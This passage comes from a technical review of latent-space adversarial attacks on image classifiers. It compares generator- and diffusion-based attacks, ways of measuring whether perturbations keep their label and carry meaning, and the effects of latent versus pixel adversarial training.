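Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to the scale of the perturbations. A Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into coarse and fine waves, showed that their perturbations were more concentrated in the coarse waves than those of any other attack they tested. Scale does not determine whether a perturbation is meaningful, however, since a smooth blotch may mean nothing and a detail as fine as a cat's whiskers is easy to describe. Blurring the latent perturbation more strongly improved the images but reduced average success from 97.8% to 82.3%, so the attack partly depended on fine variation in the latent code.

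Neither study asked people to describe what had changed. One of Zheng's pictures shows a cat with a strange paw and no mouth, which is a semantic change but takes the cat off the data manifold. For most of the other perturbations, the evidence supports only the description "smoother noise that follows the objects". DiffAttack's denoising steps seem to make the pictures more natural but change the content more. In Zheng's example, DiffAttack completely changed a vegetable in the middle of the picture and removed a watermark from the background.

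### Adding a generated difference to the original

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error by using the generator only to compute a difference. For an original image x, the attacked image is

x + G(z) − G(E(x)).

If z equals E(x), the two generated images cancel and the result is exactly x. Without this step, the results were blurred and had distorted colours. The name "chord" refers to the straight line between two points on the generator's curved range.

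The method searches a shifted copy of the generator's range. For a given photograph x, it adds the same image, x − G(E(x)), to every decoded image to restore the detail the autoencoder lost. Each change to the photograph is therefore a chord, meaning the difference between two decoded images, and one end of the chord is always G(E(x)). Because that end is fixed, the search covers at most k dimensions for a code of k numbers. The paper proves that the set of all possible chords has dimension at most 2k and presents this as a doubling of the search space, but that bound allows both ends to vary.

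The paper also argues that chords keep their meaning because both ends lie on the generator's range, but this does not follow, because adding the difference between two plausible images to a third may not produce a plausible image. If the decoded change moves an edge, the detail restored from the source image still marks the edge's old position. The paper reports that starting from the code of a target image failed for a related reason. The source image's lost detail distorted the target, so the method subtracts that detail from the target before encoding it.

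The attacker in these experiments sees only the predicted class. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with any wrong class counting as success, the average ℓ2 change after 10,000 queries was 2.4 and the SSIM was 0.997. The best competing pixel attack on each measure had an ℓ2 change of 4.7 and an SSIM of 0.940. An ℓ2 change of 2.4 spread evenly over the image is less than two brightness levels out of 255 per value, which is too small to notice. The same change concentrated in one place could turn about two pixels from black to white. These results show that the attack is hard to see, but nobody tested whether the changes had any semantic content. The same ImageNet autoencoder also worked against face classifiers, so the attack evidently doesn't need a generator that has specifically learned how faces vary.

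### The spaces compared

In the table, k is the number of values in the latent code. The visible changes are typical of the studies described so far, but they can vary with the classifier and the distance limit.

| Space | Dimension | Inversion | Typical visible change | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN input code | k, usually far below the number of pixel values | Approximate, by a second network or a search | Shape, pose, stroke thickness | Images between classes or unlike real data |
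| Early generator activations | 8,192 for a face of 786,432 pixel values | As for the GAN input code | Object shape, colour, background | Change large enough to alter the true label |
| Late generator activations | Up to 8,388,608 for the same face | As for the GAN input code | Fine texture | Almost a pixel attack |
| Normalizing flow code | Same as the image | Exact | Changes that follow the picture's content | Any noise is reachable if the latent budget is loose |
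| Latent diffusion, image code | 1/48 of the image | Approximate, with loss of fine detail | Smooth changes that follow objects | Visible alteration without clear content |
| Latent diffusion, initial noise | Same as the image code | Approximate, by running the diffusion process backwards | Different objects or layout | Badly distorted objects |
| Chord added to the original | At most k for one image | Approximate, but the error cancels when z = E(x) | Too faint to notice after many queries | Leaves the generator's range, with content untested |

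## Measuring meaning and label preservation

Researchers who designed attacks on latent diffusion models usually measured image quality but seldom checked what had changed in the picture. A single quality measure can't answer every question a researcher might have, such as whether an attacked image looks real, is close to the original, keeps its true label, or has changed in a way a person could describe.

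The answers to these questions are largely independent. If an attack closes the gap at the top of a handwritten "4", the result looks real, stays close to the original and differs from it in a way that is easy to describe, but it is now a "9". If the attack adds faint speckle instead, the digit is still a "4" and still close to the original, but the change has no semantic content. A "4" in someone else's handwriting looks real and keeps its label, but its pixels may differ greatly from the original's.

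An attack succeeds only if the true label stays the same, and the dispute over latent perturbations is mainly about whether the change has semantic content. But researchers most often report measures of realism and closeness.

| Question | Measures that address it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image look real? | FID; people judging "real or fake" | A convincing image of the wrong class |
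| Is it close to the original? | Pixel norms, SSIM, LPIPS, CLIP similarity | A small change that alters the label |
| Does it keep its true label? | People naming the class; a program, for some artificial data | Whether the change has any content |
| Can a person describe the change? | Attribute scores; people comparing the two images | Content outside the list of attributes |

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), which presents a method for testing image classifiers, measures label preservation, ambiguity and visual quality separately. Human evaluators decide whether each generated image still shows its original class, and they can answer "unsure". The share of unsure answers is the ambiguity score. Visual quality has its own measure because a cartoon-like picture may show the right object and still be a poor test of a classifier meant for photographs.

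### FID, LPIPS and CLIP similarity

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a group of images with a group of real ones. A network called Inception turns each image into a vector of features, and FID treats each group of vectors as a Gaussian. If the two Gaussians have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower FID means the groups are more alike. The formula does not use labels or compare each attacked image with its original. If an attack turned every "4" in a balanced test set into a flawless "9" and every "9" into a flawless "4", the FID would hardly change, even though all of those images would have the wrong label.

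LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images. It passes both through a trained network, takes the squared differences between their activations at several layers, and averages them over the image. It weights these differences using people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks more like an original. Because of the averaging, LPIPS is a poor guide to whether the label has changed when a small region determines it. Closing the gap in a "4" can turn it into a "9", but may barely affect the score because few pixels change. New grass behind a dog may affect the score a lot without changing the label.

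CLIP similarity compares two images, or an image and a caption, by turning each into a vector with CLIP's image or text encoder and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The score depends mostly on the general subject, so a cat with a malformed paw and no mouth, like the one in Zheng's results, could still match "a photo of a cat" well. CLIP also responds to writing inside a picture, so the word "cat" on a mug can raise the score for that caption. If an attack uses CLIP to guide its search, a good CLIP score afterwards is not an independent test.

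### Robustness measured in latent space

Buzhinsky and colleagues proposed eight metrics that measure how robust a classifier is to changes in latent space. Six of them form three pairs, each with one metric for images generated from random codes and one for reconstructions of real images.

| | Generated images | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no perturbation | Latent generation accuracy | Latent reconstruction accuracy |
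| Average size of the smallest latent perturbation that causes an error | Latent adversarial generation severity | Latent adversarial reconstruction severity |
| Share of images that withstand all latent perturbations up to a set size | Latent adversarial generation accuracy | Latent adversarial reconstruction accuracy |

The other two describe a single image. Local latent noise accuracy is the share of random latent perturbations that leave the classifier's answer correct, and local latent adversarial robustness measures the size of the smallest harmful perturbation.

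The noise must be plausible for these numbers to mean much. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance ε² to a standard Gaussian code would raise the variance of each coordinate to 1 + ε², giving codes unlike those the generator saw in training. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore use

z′ = (z + ε·n) / √(1 + ε²),

where n is standard Gaussian noise. The division brings the variance back to 1. Their adversarial search likewise starts from the shrunken code z/√(1 + ε²), then looks for the shortest addition that produces an error. They divide its length by the square root of the number of latent dimensions. In their face model, which has 511 dimensions, a size of 0.1 is an ordinary length of about 2.3, or a tenth of the length of a typical code.

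Classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tended to score better on the adversarial metrics for faces and scenes. With ε = 0.5, the most accurate face classifier (97.5%) had an average smallest perturbation of 0.097, compared with 0.080 for a deliberately undertrained one (95.0%). This fits the argument that latent errors are ordinary generalization errors, although each data set had only five small classifiers. The metrics tend to overstate robustness because gradient search may miss the shortest perturbation.

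The metrics assume that perturbed images are realistic and keep their labels. Each label comes from a class-specific generator, with no human check, and an image is presumed plausible if its latent code is likely. The second assumption failed on CelebA. With ε = 0.5, roughly half of the smallest perturbations that Buzhinsky and colleagues found produced visual artefacts, even though the perturbed codes were more likely under the Gaussian than the original ones. Starting from a more strongly shrunken code (ε = 1) improved the images. Either a weak classifier or a weak generator can therefore cause a low score.

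### Asking people what an image shows

The direct way to check a label is to ask people. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) did this for 4,800 adversarial images, which they made with StyleGAN and also used to train classifiers. There were 400 images for each of 12 classes from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects.

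StyleGAN has two sets of internal variables that an attacker can change. The style variables control things like viewpoint, furniture and colour, and the noise variables control fine detail. Half of the images came from changes to style and half from changes to noise. Three workers chose a class for each image, and the majority vote became its label. Other workers judged whether images were real or generated.

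| | Majority vote matched the intended class | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN images with no perturbation | not reported | 74.7% |
| Noise variables changed | 99.7% | 74.3% |
| Style variables changed | 98.7% | 70.8% |
| All adversarial images | 99.2% | not reported |

The baseline for realism is the unperturbed StyleGAN images, so the attack reduced realism by at most about four percentage points beyond any loss from the generator itself. Poursaeed and colleagues also showed workers 2,400 real photographs but did not report how many were judged to be real, so the results don't show how far the adversarial images fell short of photographs.

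The design of the attack helps explain the strong label results. The search usually took 2 to 10 small steps and stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer, so it was unlikely to turn a bedroom into a church.

The noise-based images scored slightly higher than the style-based ones on tests of realism and label preservation, but Poursaeed and colleagues describe the changes in them as subtle and imperceptible. An attack can evidently pass both tests because it changes nothing that a person would notice. The style changes, which included new colours, different poses and objects added or removed, are much better evidence that latent perturbations can be meaningful.

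In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) count a generated image as a success only if the classifier gets it wrong and people still see the digit that the generator was supposed to draw. Their method retrains the generator's weights, rather than changing the latent code, so that random codes produce digits that a chosen classifier mislabels. The target classifier was certified against pixel attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on 94.2% of test images.

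People saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled this classifier. To measure the effect of the retraining, Dunn and colleagues also collected errors from the same kind of generator without retraining. These were far rarer, and people saw the intended digit in only 66% of them. About a third were therefore not real classifier errors, because selecting images that a classifier gets wrong also selects badly drawn images.

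The same images did worse on realism. Workers asked to pick the generated digit out of a group of ten failed about 50% of the time, whereas they would have failed 90% of the time if the images were perfectly realistic. The images were also not close to the training images. Among ten that looked similar to the training data, the smallest ℓ2 distance to any training image was 3.28, about twice the size of a typical ℓ2 attack on digits. Dunn and colleagues accept both results, because they define an adversarial example as any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not.

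### How label changes inflate success rates

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, show how much difference a human check can make. They ran the same latent search with a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion. The search starts with 25 slightly altered copies of a latent code, keeps the ten whose images come closest to fooling the classifier, combines and mutates them, and repeats this for up to 250 rounds. It keeps each coordinate within the range seen for that generator but doesn't limit the distance from the starting code. Two people then assigned each image that fooled the classifier to a class or said it belonged to none.

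With a VAE trained on handwritten digits and the larger of two mutation sizes, the count went as follows:

- The search started from 99 correctly classified digits and changed the classifier's answer for all 99.
- Both assessors accepted 73 of the resulting images as digits.
- Of those, 36 still showed the original digit.

Without the human check, the success rate would be 99/99, or 100%. With it, the rate is 36/99, or 36%, which is the product of the rates at the three stages (1.00 × 0.737 × 0.493 ≈ 0.36). For the 37 accepted images that had lost their original label, the classifier's new answer may sometimes have been correct. The assessors disagreed on some of the remaining 26 images, so 36% may be a little low, but even if all 26 had kept their labels, the rate would be only 63%.

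At this mutation size, the search fooled the classifier from at least 97% of the starting images with every generator and every task. The confirmed rates were much lower and varied widely:

| Confirmed success, as a share of starting images | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 36% | 42% | 14% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 7% | 43% |
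| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 60% | 44% | 86% |

Without checking the results, the comparison would have shown almost no difference between the generators and ranked the GAN last on handwritten digits, where it had the most confirmed successes. The VAE's ImageNet figures are uncertain because they come from only 14 images of teddy bears and 25 of pizzas.

The search may not have caused every lost label. The GAN and Stable Diffusion started from random codes, and Maryam and colleagues accepted a starting image if the classifier gave the intended answer. They did not ask people about the starting images, so some may never have shown the intended class.

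Their results are far from the 99.2% of Poursaeed and colleagues, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Maryam and colleagues' search could move far from its starting code, and it worked on digits, where a single stroke can turn one class into another. Label preservation depends on the generator, the task and the stopping rule, so it needs to be checked in each new experiment.

Some papers report success rates without such a check. In *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) estimate the distribution of VAE codes for each class. Their attack deliberately moves an image towards another class by mixing into its code a vector from the class that a helper classifier ranks second most likely. The training loss rewards images in which this second class is at least as probable as the first, and penalises differences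 from the original.

Upadhyay and Mukherjee report that about 50% of the attacked digits fooled an adversarially trained network, about five times the rate of the best published pixel attack. They show examples with human labels but do not count how many images kept their class. The success rate rose from about 30% to about 50% as they lowered the weight on the original code from 0.6 to zero and raised the weight on the added vector from 0.8 to 1. At the higher rate, the decoded image came entirely from the added vector. If labels survived only as often as in Maryam and colleagues' VAE test on digits, counting only the images that kept their class would lower the 50% rate to about 18%. The attacks differ, so this only illustrates how much the missing count could matter.

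### Human judgements of diffusion-based attacks

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of how attacked images look to people. It had 346 participants and covered six attacks on ImageNet photographs. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. Of the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack and ACA perturb latent codes, while AdvPP samples from a distribution that favours images that cause errors and resemble the original.

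Each participant rated 50 real images and 50 images from one attack on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants first had to pass colour vision and comprehension tests, and further checks identified people who were not paying attention.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks for evidence that two averages are nearly the same. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference would not establish this, because the study might have been too small to detect one. No attack met the criterion for equivalence, which was an average rating demonstrably within 0.2 points of the average for real images.

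| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 1,865 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 793 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 1,329 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 696 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 548 |
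| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 147 |

Even AdvPP, whose images were the hardest to spot, had a gap more than five times the permitted margin. Its rating also covers only the 8% of images on which it succeeded, which probably needed the smallest changes. ACA's images were the second hardest to spot, although Fazlija and colleagues describe them as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. A judgement of realism therefore cannot replace a measure of how close an image is to its original.

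The last column is a version of FID that uses features from a newer network, DINOv2. Its ranking of the attacks is almost the reverse of the human ranking. Natural Color Fool gets by far the best score, although it often recolours the whole picture conspicuously. Sample size probably explains part of this, because a Fréchet distance estimated from few images tends to be too high, and the success rates imply about 2,700 images for Natural Color Fool but only about 240 for AdvPP. Kernel distance, another comparison between groups of features, is less prone to this bias. It ranked SemanticAdv and AdvPP first but still placed Natural Color Fool ahead of DiffAttack and ACA, so sample size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

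Measures that compare each attacked image with its original also agreed only weakly with human ratings. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, and even the best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with those ratings. They also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It recognised 96% of the real images and at least 89% of the images from four attacks, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

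DiffAttack did much better in the small study by Shaar and colleagues, where people took more than half of its images for originals. The two studies used different questions and very different numbers of people. Fazlija and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network, which probably forced every attack to make larger changes. Their definition of an adversarial example requires that the human label stay unchanged, but their rating task, like that of Shaar and colleagues, tests only whether an image looks modified.

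### Scoring the content of a change

In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) offer a way to measure what a latent perturbation has changed. They take plain gradient steps in latent space until the classifier's score for the chosen answer reaches a target. For a yes-or-no question about a face, they raised scores below 0.5 to 0.75 and lowered the others to 0.25.

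Separate models then predict a list of attributes, such as glasses or lipstick, before and after the change. If gₐ is the model for attribute a, x the original image and x′ the new one, the score is

φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range of a.

The range is 1 for an attribute that is either present or absent. Suppose the search changes an image of a woman so that a classifier no longer labels her young. The predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.90 to 0.30, and that of glasses rises from 0.05 to 0.06. Lipstick scores (0.30 − 0.90)/1 = −0.60 and glasses score 0.01, so the change removed the lipstick and had almost no effect on glasses. For a numerical attribute such as head angle, a 30-degree turn in a possible range of 180 degrees would score about 0.17.

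Goldwasser and Hooker summarise a classifier's behaviour by combining the scores from many images, reversing a score's sign whenever the search lowered the classifier's output. The lipstick score in the example becomes +0.60, which counts as evidence that this classifier associates lipstick with youth.

They tested the method on CelebA with StyleGAN3 and classifiers for youth, attractiveness, gender and smiling. They scored attributes for the first three but not for smiling, because it is a simple concept. Across 100 images, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the main features that the classifiers associated with being young, attractive and female. The youth classifier also responded to bushy eyebrows and lower cheekbones, and the gender classifier to facial hair. When the search moved one picture of a woman towards "old", she had whiter hair and wore less makeup.

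People can describe these changes, which supports the view that latent perturbations are meaningful. But as with the digits that Dombrowski and colleagues altered, the classifier's new answer may be correct, so the scores do not show that it made a mistake. The measurement is also partly circular. To save computation, Goldwasser and Hooker use logistic regression to predict the attributes from the latent code, which is the same code that the search changes. A step could therefore raise an attribute's score without making the attribute more visible in the image. A separate model that predicted attributes from the finished image would be a better check, and their formula allows one.

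The scores can also miss content that is not on the list. In one test, the search visibly shortened a person's hair to change the predicted gender, but CelebA has no attribute for hair length, so the scores did not record the change. If every score is close to zero, the perturbation may be noise-like, or it may have changed something not on the list.

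## Training image classifiers on latent perturbations

Adversarial training normally uses pixel perturbations, but the search for the worst perturbation can also run in latent space. In the version by Stutz and colleagues, training seeks the classifier parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max_ζ loss(f_θ(G(z + ζ)), y), where z = E(x) and ‖ζ‖ ≤ η.

For each image, the search looks among nearby latent codes for the one whose decoded picture the current classifier handles worst. The classifier then trains on that picture with the original label. As the classifier improves, the search has to find new weaknesses.

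The results of such training can provide evidence about what latent perturbations contain, which is disputed. If they are plausible new images with correct labels, training on them adds hard examples to the data set, which should raise accuracy on ordinary images but give little protection against pixel attacks, since those mostly leave the manifold. If latent search mostly returns noise-like errors, training on them should resemble training on pixel perturbations, which usually makes pixel attacks less effective but lowers ordinary accuracy. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Yüksel and colleagues, pixel training reduced ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 86.3%. If the generator is poor, blurred or mislabelled images may lower accuracy without protecting against any attacks.

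### Accuracy on ordinary images

Stutz and colleagues got their largest gains on FONTS, where they knew the manifold exactly, and especially with few training images. The benefit remained when they used a VAE-GAN to learn the manifold of the same letters. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and smaller still on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of learning those datasets' manifolds.

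Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They replaced the learned generator with a procedure that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the image, and searched for the settings that raised the loss most. This recovered the gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST and worked better than choosing the settings at random. Since exact transformations helped on the same data sets, the problem was the learned generators. However, this approach requires knowing in advance which transformations leave the label unchanged.

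Yüksel and colleagues moved to CIFAR-10 and compared the VAE-GAN method with perturbations in the latent space of a normalizing flow. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. Mixup, a common way to enlarge a data set, blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Training method | All training images | 5% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops and flips | 95.2% | 64.1% |
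| Mixup | 95.9% | 73.4% |
| Latent attack, VAE-GAN | 94.2% | 58.9% |
| Random latent noise, flow | 96.3% | 70.1% |
| Latent attack, flow | 96.6% | 80.4% |

Training on VAE-GAN perturbations lowered accuracy, while training on flow perturbations raised it, with the largest gains when data were scarce. With the full training set, random latent noise accounted for 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained, so searching for perturbations that cause errors added little. The search mattered much more with 5% of the images, where noise accounted for only 6.0 of the 16.3 points.

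Yüksel and colleagues attribute the flow's better results to its exact inversion, but their comparison doesn't isolate that factor. They ran the VAE-GAN with settings designed for CelebA and a latent code of only 25 numbers, and they trained it without the crops and flips they used for the flow. When they removed crops and flips from every method, accuracy with 5% of the images was 49.8% for standard training, 49.4% for the VAE-GAN and 58.2% for the flow. The VAE-GAN then did almost no harm, and the flow's advantage over standard training was about half as large. They leave it to future work to separate the effect of exact inversion from that of a better generative model.

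Another of their results casts doubt on the idea that the gain comes from staying on the data manifold. They trained classifiers on 5% of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Standard training reached 81.2% accuracy, and adding perturbations from a flow trained on house numbers raised this to 86.9%. Using a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles but no house numbers, raised it to 90.5%. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that exact inversion may explain the transfer, because it holds even for images off the manifold. Apparently, a perturbation is useful in training if it varies the image without destroying its label, even if the resulting image lies off the manifold.

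Training with a poorer generator can greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbations from a conditional VAE, which receives the class label along with the latent code. Ordinary accuracy fell from 91.80% to 78.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.26% to 45.21% on CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that their VAE blurred CIFAR-10 images even after small perturbations and call it inadequate for CIFAR-100.

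The ImageNet experiments used a StyleGAN and followed the setup of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, in which Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on pixel and latent perturbations together. Training on latent perturbations alone raised ordinary accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10%. Training on pixel perturbations alone lowered it to 73.31%, but training on both kinds raised it to 77.96%.

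Poursaeed and colleagues also got gains with StyleGAN, though smaller ones. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN scenes and from 95.7% to 96.2% on labelling faces as male or female. A classifier trained on LSUN to tell cars from cats also improved on ImageNet photographs of the same objects, from 91.4% to 92.0%. Differences this small could partly reflect variation between training runs, and there is only one figure for each classifier. Still, results improved in every task they tried, including object detection and labelling the individual pixels of a scene.

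Poursaeed and colleagues discarded an image if the search needed more than ten steps to fool the classifier, because long searches tended to produce unrealistic images. When they trained instead on images made by Song and colleagues' method, which searches a GAN without a starting image, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.5% to 98.2% for handwritten digits, from 97.8% to 96.4% for house numbers and from 98.0% to 96.9% for faces. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drop to lower image quality. Wrong labels probably contributed too, since the people who checked Song and colleagues' digits did not always see the intended digit, and a classifier trained on such an image still learns the intended label.

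### Protection against pixel attacks

Xiao and colleagues tested each kind of training against each kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, their pixel attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and their latent attack had a budget of 0.1 in a 128-dimensional latent space. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Trained on | Ordinary images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
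| Pixel perturbations | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Latent perturbations | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Latent training gave no protection against pixel attacks. It did slightly worse than ordinary training, including on handwritten digits (2.11% against 3.92%). On ImageNet, latent-trained classifiers got 0.03% of images right under pixel attack. Pixel training gave little protection against latent attacks.

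The last row is more surprising, because training on both kinds of perturbation gave almost the full benefit of each. On digits, the jointly trained classifier scored 95.70% under pixel attack and 96.03% under latent attack. The two attacks evidently exploit largely separate weaknesses, as expected under the first view. But this doesn't show that latent perturbations are meaningful, because blur and speckle would also be separate problems for a classifier, and neither has semantic content.

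Stutz and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training, which gave better ordinary accuracy than pixel training alone but less resistance to pixel attacks. They argue that pixel training lowers accuracy because the classifier has to learn noise patterns on top of its actual task. More data can make up for this. On FONTS, pixel training matched the accuracy of normal training when it had roughly one and a half to two times as many images.

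Poursaeed and colleagues report an exception to the pattern. Their classifier, trained on StyleGAN perturbations of LSUN scenes, kept 39.4% accuracy under a PGD pixel attack that was absent from its training. A classifier trained on that attack kept 56.7%, but its accuracy on ordinary images was only 81.2%, compared with 89.5% for the StyleGAN-trained classifier. The StyleGAN-trained classifier also did much better under an attack that bends the image (47.8% versus 5.1%) and somewhat better under one that changes its colours (52.3% versus 37.9%).

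One likely reason is that their search also changed StyleGAN's noise variables, which control fine detail. Such changes can come close to pixel perturbations, which a VAE can't produce because it blurs its images. But the latent-trained ImageNet classifiers also learned from a StyleGAN and had no resistance to pixel attacks, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the choice of variables matters a great deal. One way to test this would be to train one classifier on style changes and another on noise changes, then run pixel attacks on both.

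#### Pixel-trained classifiers under latent attack

Studies disagree about whether pixel training protects classifiers against latent attacks. Yüksel and colleagues found that it made classifiers more vulnerable to a flow-based latent attack, whereas latent training raised accuracy under that attack from 58.8% to 76.4%. Xiao and colleagues found that pixel training helped slightly, raising accuracy from 3.41% to 8.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.26% to 7.23% on ImageNet. But their standard classifiers' accuracy was already so close to zero that pixel training could hardly have lowered it.

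The BigGAN experiments by Dunn and colleagues suggest that the benefit of pixel training depends on how much fine detail the attack can use, since it helped against changes in the generator's late layers but not in its early ones. When the search could change every layer, the average perturbation length needed to fool the classifier was 4.2 for the standard ResNet-50, but 36 and 35 for the two pixel-trained versions. Such a search can exploit the standard network's weakness to fine texture, and pixel training removes much of that weakness.

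EfficientNet-B4, a more accurate network with no adversarial training, also scored 36 in this test, so a network can reach that level of resistance without pixel training.

### Attacks along principal components

Xiao and colleagues designed a second attack that needs no generator. For each class, they computed the covariance matrix of the training images. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular patterns of pixels, also known as principal components, and each eigenvalue measures how much the images vary along one pattern. The attack, which they call an eigenspace attack, may add only combinations of chosen patterns:

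x′ = x + A_yᵀΔz, with ‖Δz‖₂ ≤ ε,

where the rows of A_y are the chosen eigenvectors for class y. Because these are perpendicular and have length 1, the image moves exactly as far as Δz is long. A restricted attack and an ordinary ℓ2 pixel attack can therefore share the same budget, which is impossible with a learned generator. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues stand in for the manifold, and those with the smallest stand in for directions that leave it.

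On CIFAR-10, an attack restricted to the top 500 patterns reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to 12%, while one restricted to the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%. An unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%. For the same distance in pixels, the classifier was more sensitive to the patterns along which images vary most.

The reported figures for adversarially trained classifiers don't support a conclusion in either direction. Xiao and colleagues conclude that attacks along the top patterns are stronger here too, but their text gives accuracies of 58.74% against the bottom 1,000 patterns and 66.43% against the top 1,000, which would mean the opposite. The labels may be swapped, since the same sentence introduces the patterns in the order "first or last". Both accuracies are also below the 73.22% they report for an unrestricted attack on this classifier. A restricted attack can't beat the best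 unrestricted one at the same budget, so the tests either used different budgets or contain another error.

The result for the standard classifier is sounder, but it is weaker evidence about the manifold than it seems. The top 500 patterns span a flat region with about a sixth of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and most images in that region don't look like photographs. The bottom 500 are also an extreme choice, since they contain the variations rarest in the data. A random set of 500 directions outside the top 500 would be a fairer comparison.

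Xiao and colleagues also trained classifiers on these restricted perturbations. Training with only the top 100 patterns gave the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, 96.17%, but no useful resistance to unrestricted pixel attacks. Training with the bottom patterns did not improve ordinary accuracy. The size of the gain is unclear because, in their main eigenspace experiment, the standard classifier scored 92.14% and the adversarially trained one scored 95.71%. Adversarial training on pixels rarely raises ordinary accuracy like that, so the training settings may have differed.

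### A Gaussian model of the two kinds of training

Xiao and colleagues explained why the two defences are separate by analysing a case that can be solved exactly. The images of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The classifier estimates μ and Σ during training, then classifies an image x by the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x. The generator is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere. If the images lie exactly on a flat manifold, the generator's singular value along each principal component is √λ, where λ is the variance of the images along that component. A latent step of fixed length therefore moves the image furthest in the directions in which real images vary most.

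Adversarial training leaves the estimate of μ unchanged but inflates the variances. For latent training, the ratio of the new variance to the old one is

1/2 + 1/L + √(1/4 + 1/L),

and for pixel training it is

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)).

L penalizes the size of the perturbation, so a larger L means a smaller budget. The first ratio is the same for every direction on the manifold. The second is close to 1 when λ is large and grows rapidly as λ shrinks.

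The invented digit generator from the discussion of geometry had singular values of 5 for stroke thickness and 0.1 for faint texture. In this model, those correspond to variances of 25 and 0.01. With L = 2 for both kinds of training, which is only for illustration because the two budgets are in different units, the estimates become:

| | Stroke thickness | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the data | 25 | 0.01 |
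| Variance after latent training | 46.7 | 0.019 |
| Variance after pixel training | 26.0 | 0.58 |

The classifier gives each direction a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Pixel training therefore barely changes the weight on thickness but cuts the weight on faint texture, where a pixel attack would do the most damage, by a factor of about 58.

Latent training divides both weights by 1.87. Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change the sign of the total, so the classifier makes the same predictions as before. The exact-manifold case therefore explains why latent training gives no protection against pixel attacks, but not why it helped against latent attacks in the experiments.

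The attacker in this model maximizes a loss that measures how improbable an image is under the estimated distribution, not whether the classifier gets it wrong. The worst perturbation therefore pushes an image away from the mean of its own class, even when that also takes it further from the other class. Xiao and colleagues prove that latent perturbations can raise this loss considerably, but a higher loss does not necessarily mean more errors.

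The predicted changes in variance appear in real data. Xiao and colleagues made adversarial images for classifiers trained in each way on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then computed the variances of the resulting data sets. Latent training increased the largest variances, while pixel training increased the smallest. They also found that their latent attack changed images mainly along the top principal components.

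### Why latent attacks look strong in some studies and weak in others

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are powerful and that adversarial training neglects them. Their latent attack reduced a standard classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.41%. But on Squiggles, where a program recomputed the true label after every change, the classifier was still 94.8% accurate under the best latent attack. Stutz and colleagues also found it harder to cause errors with latent perturbations than with pixel perturbations.

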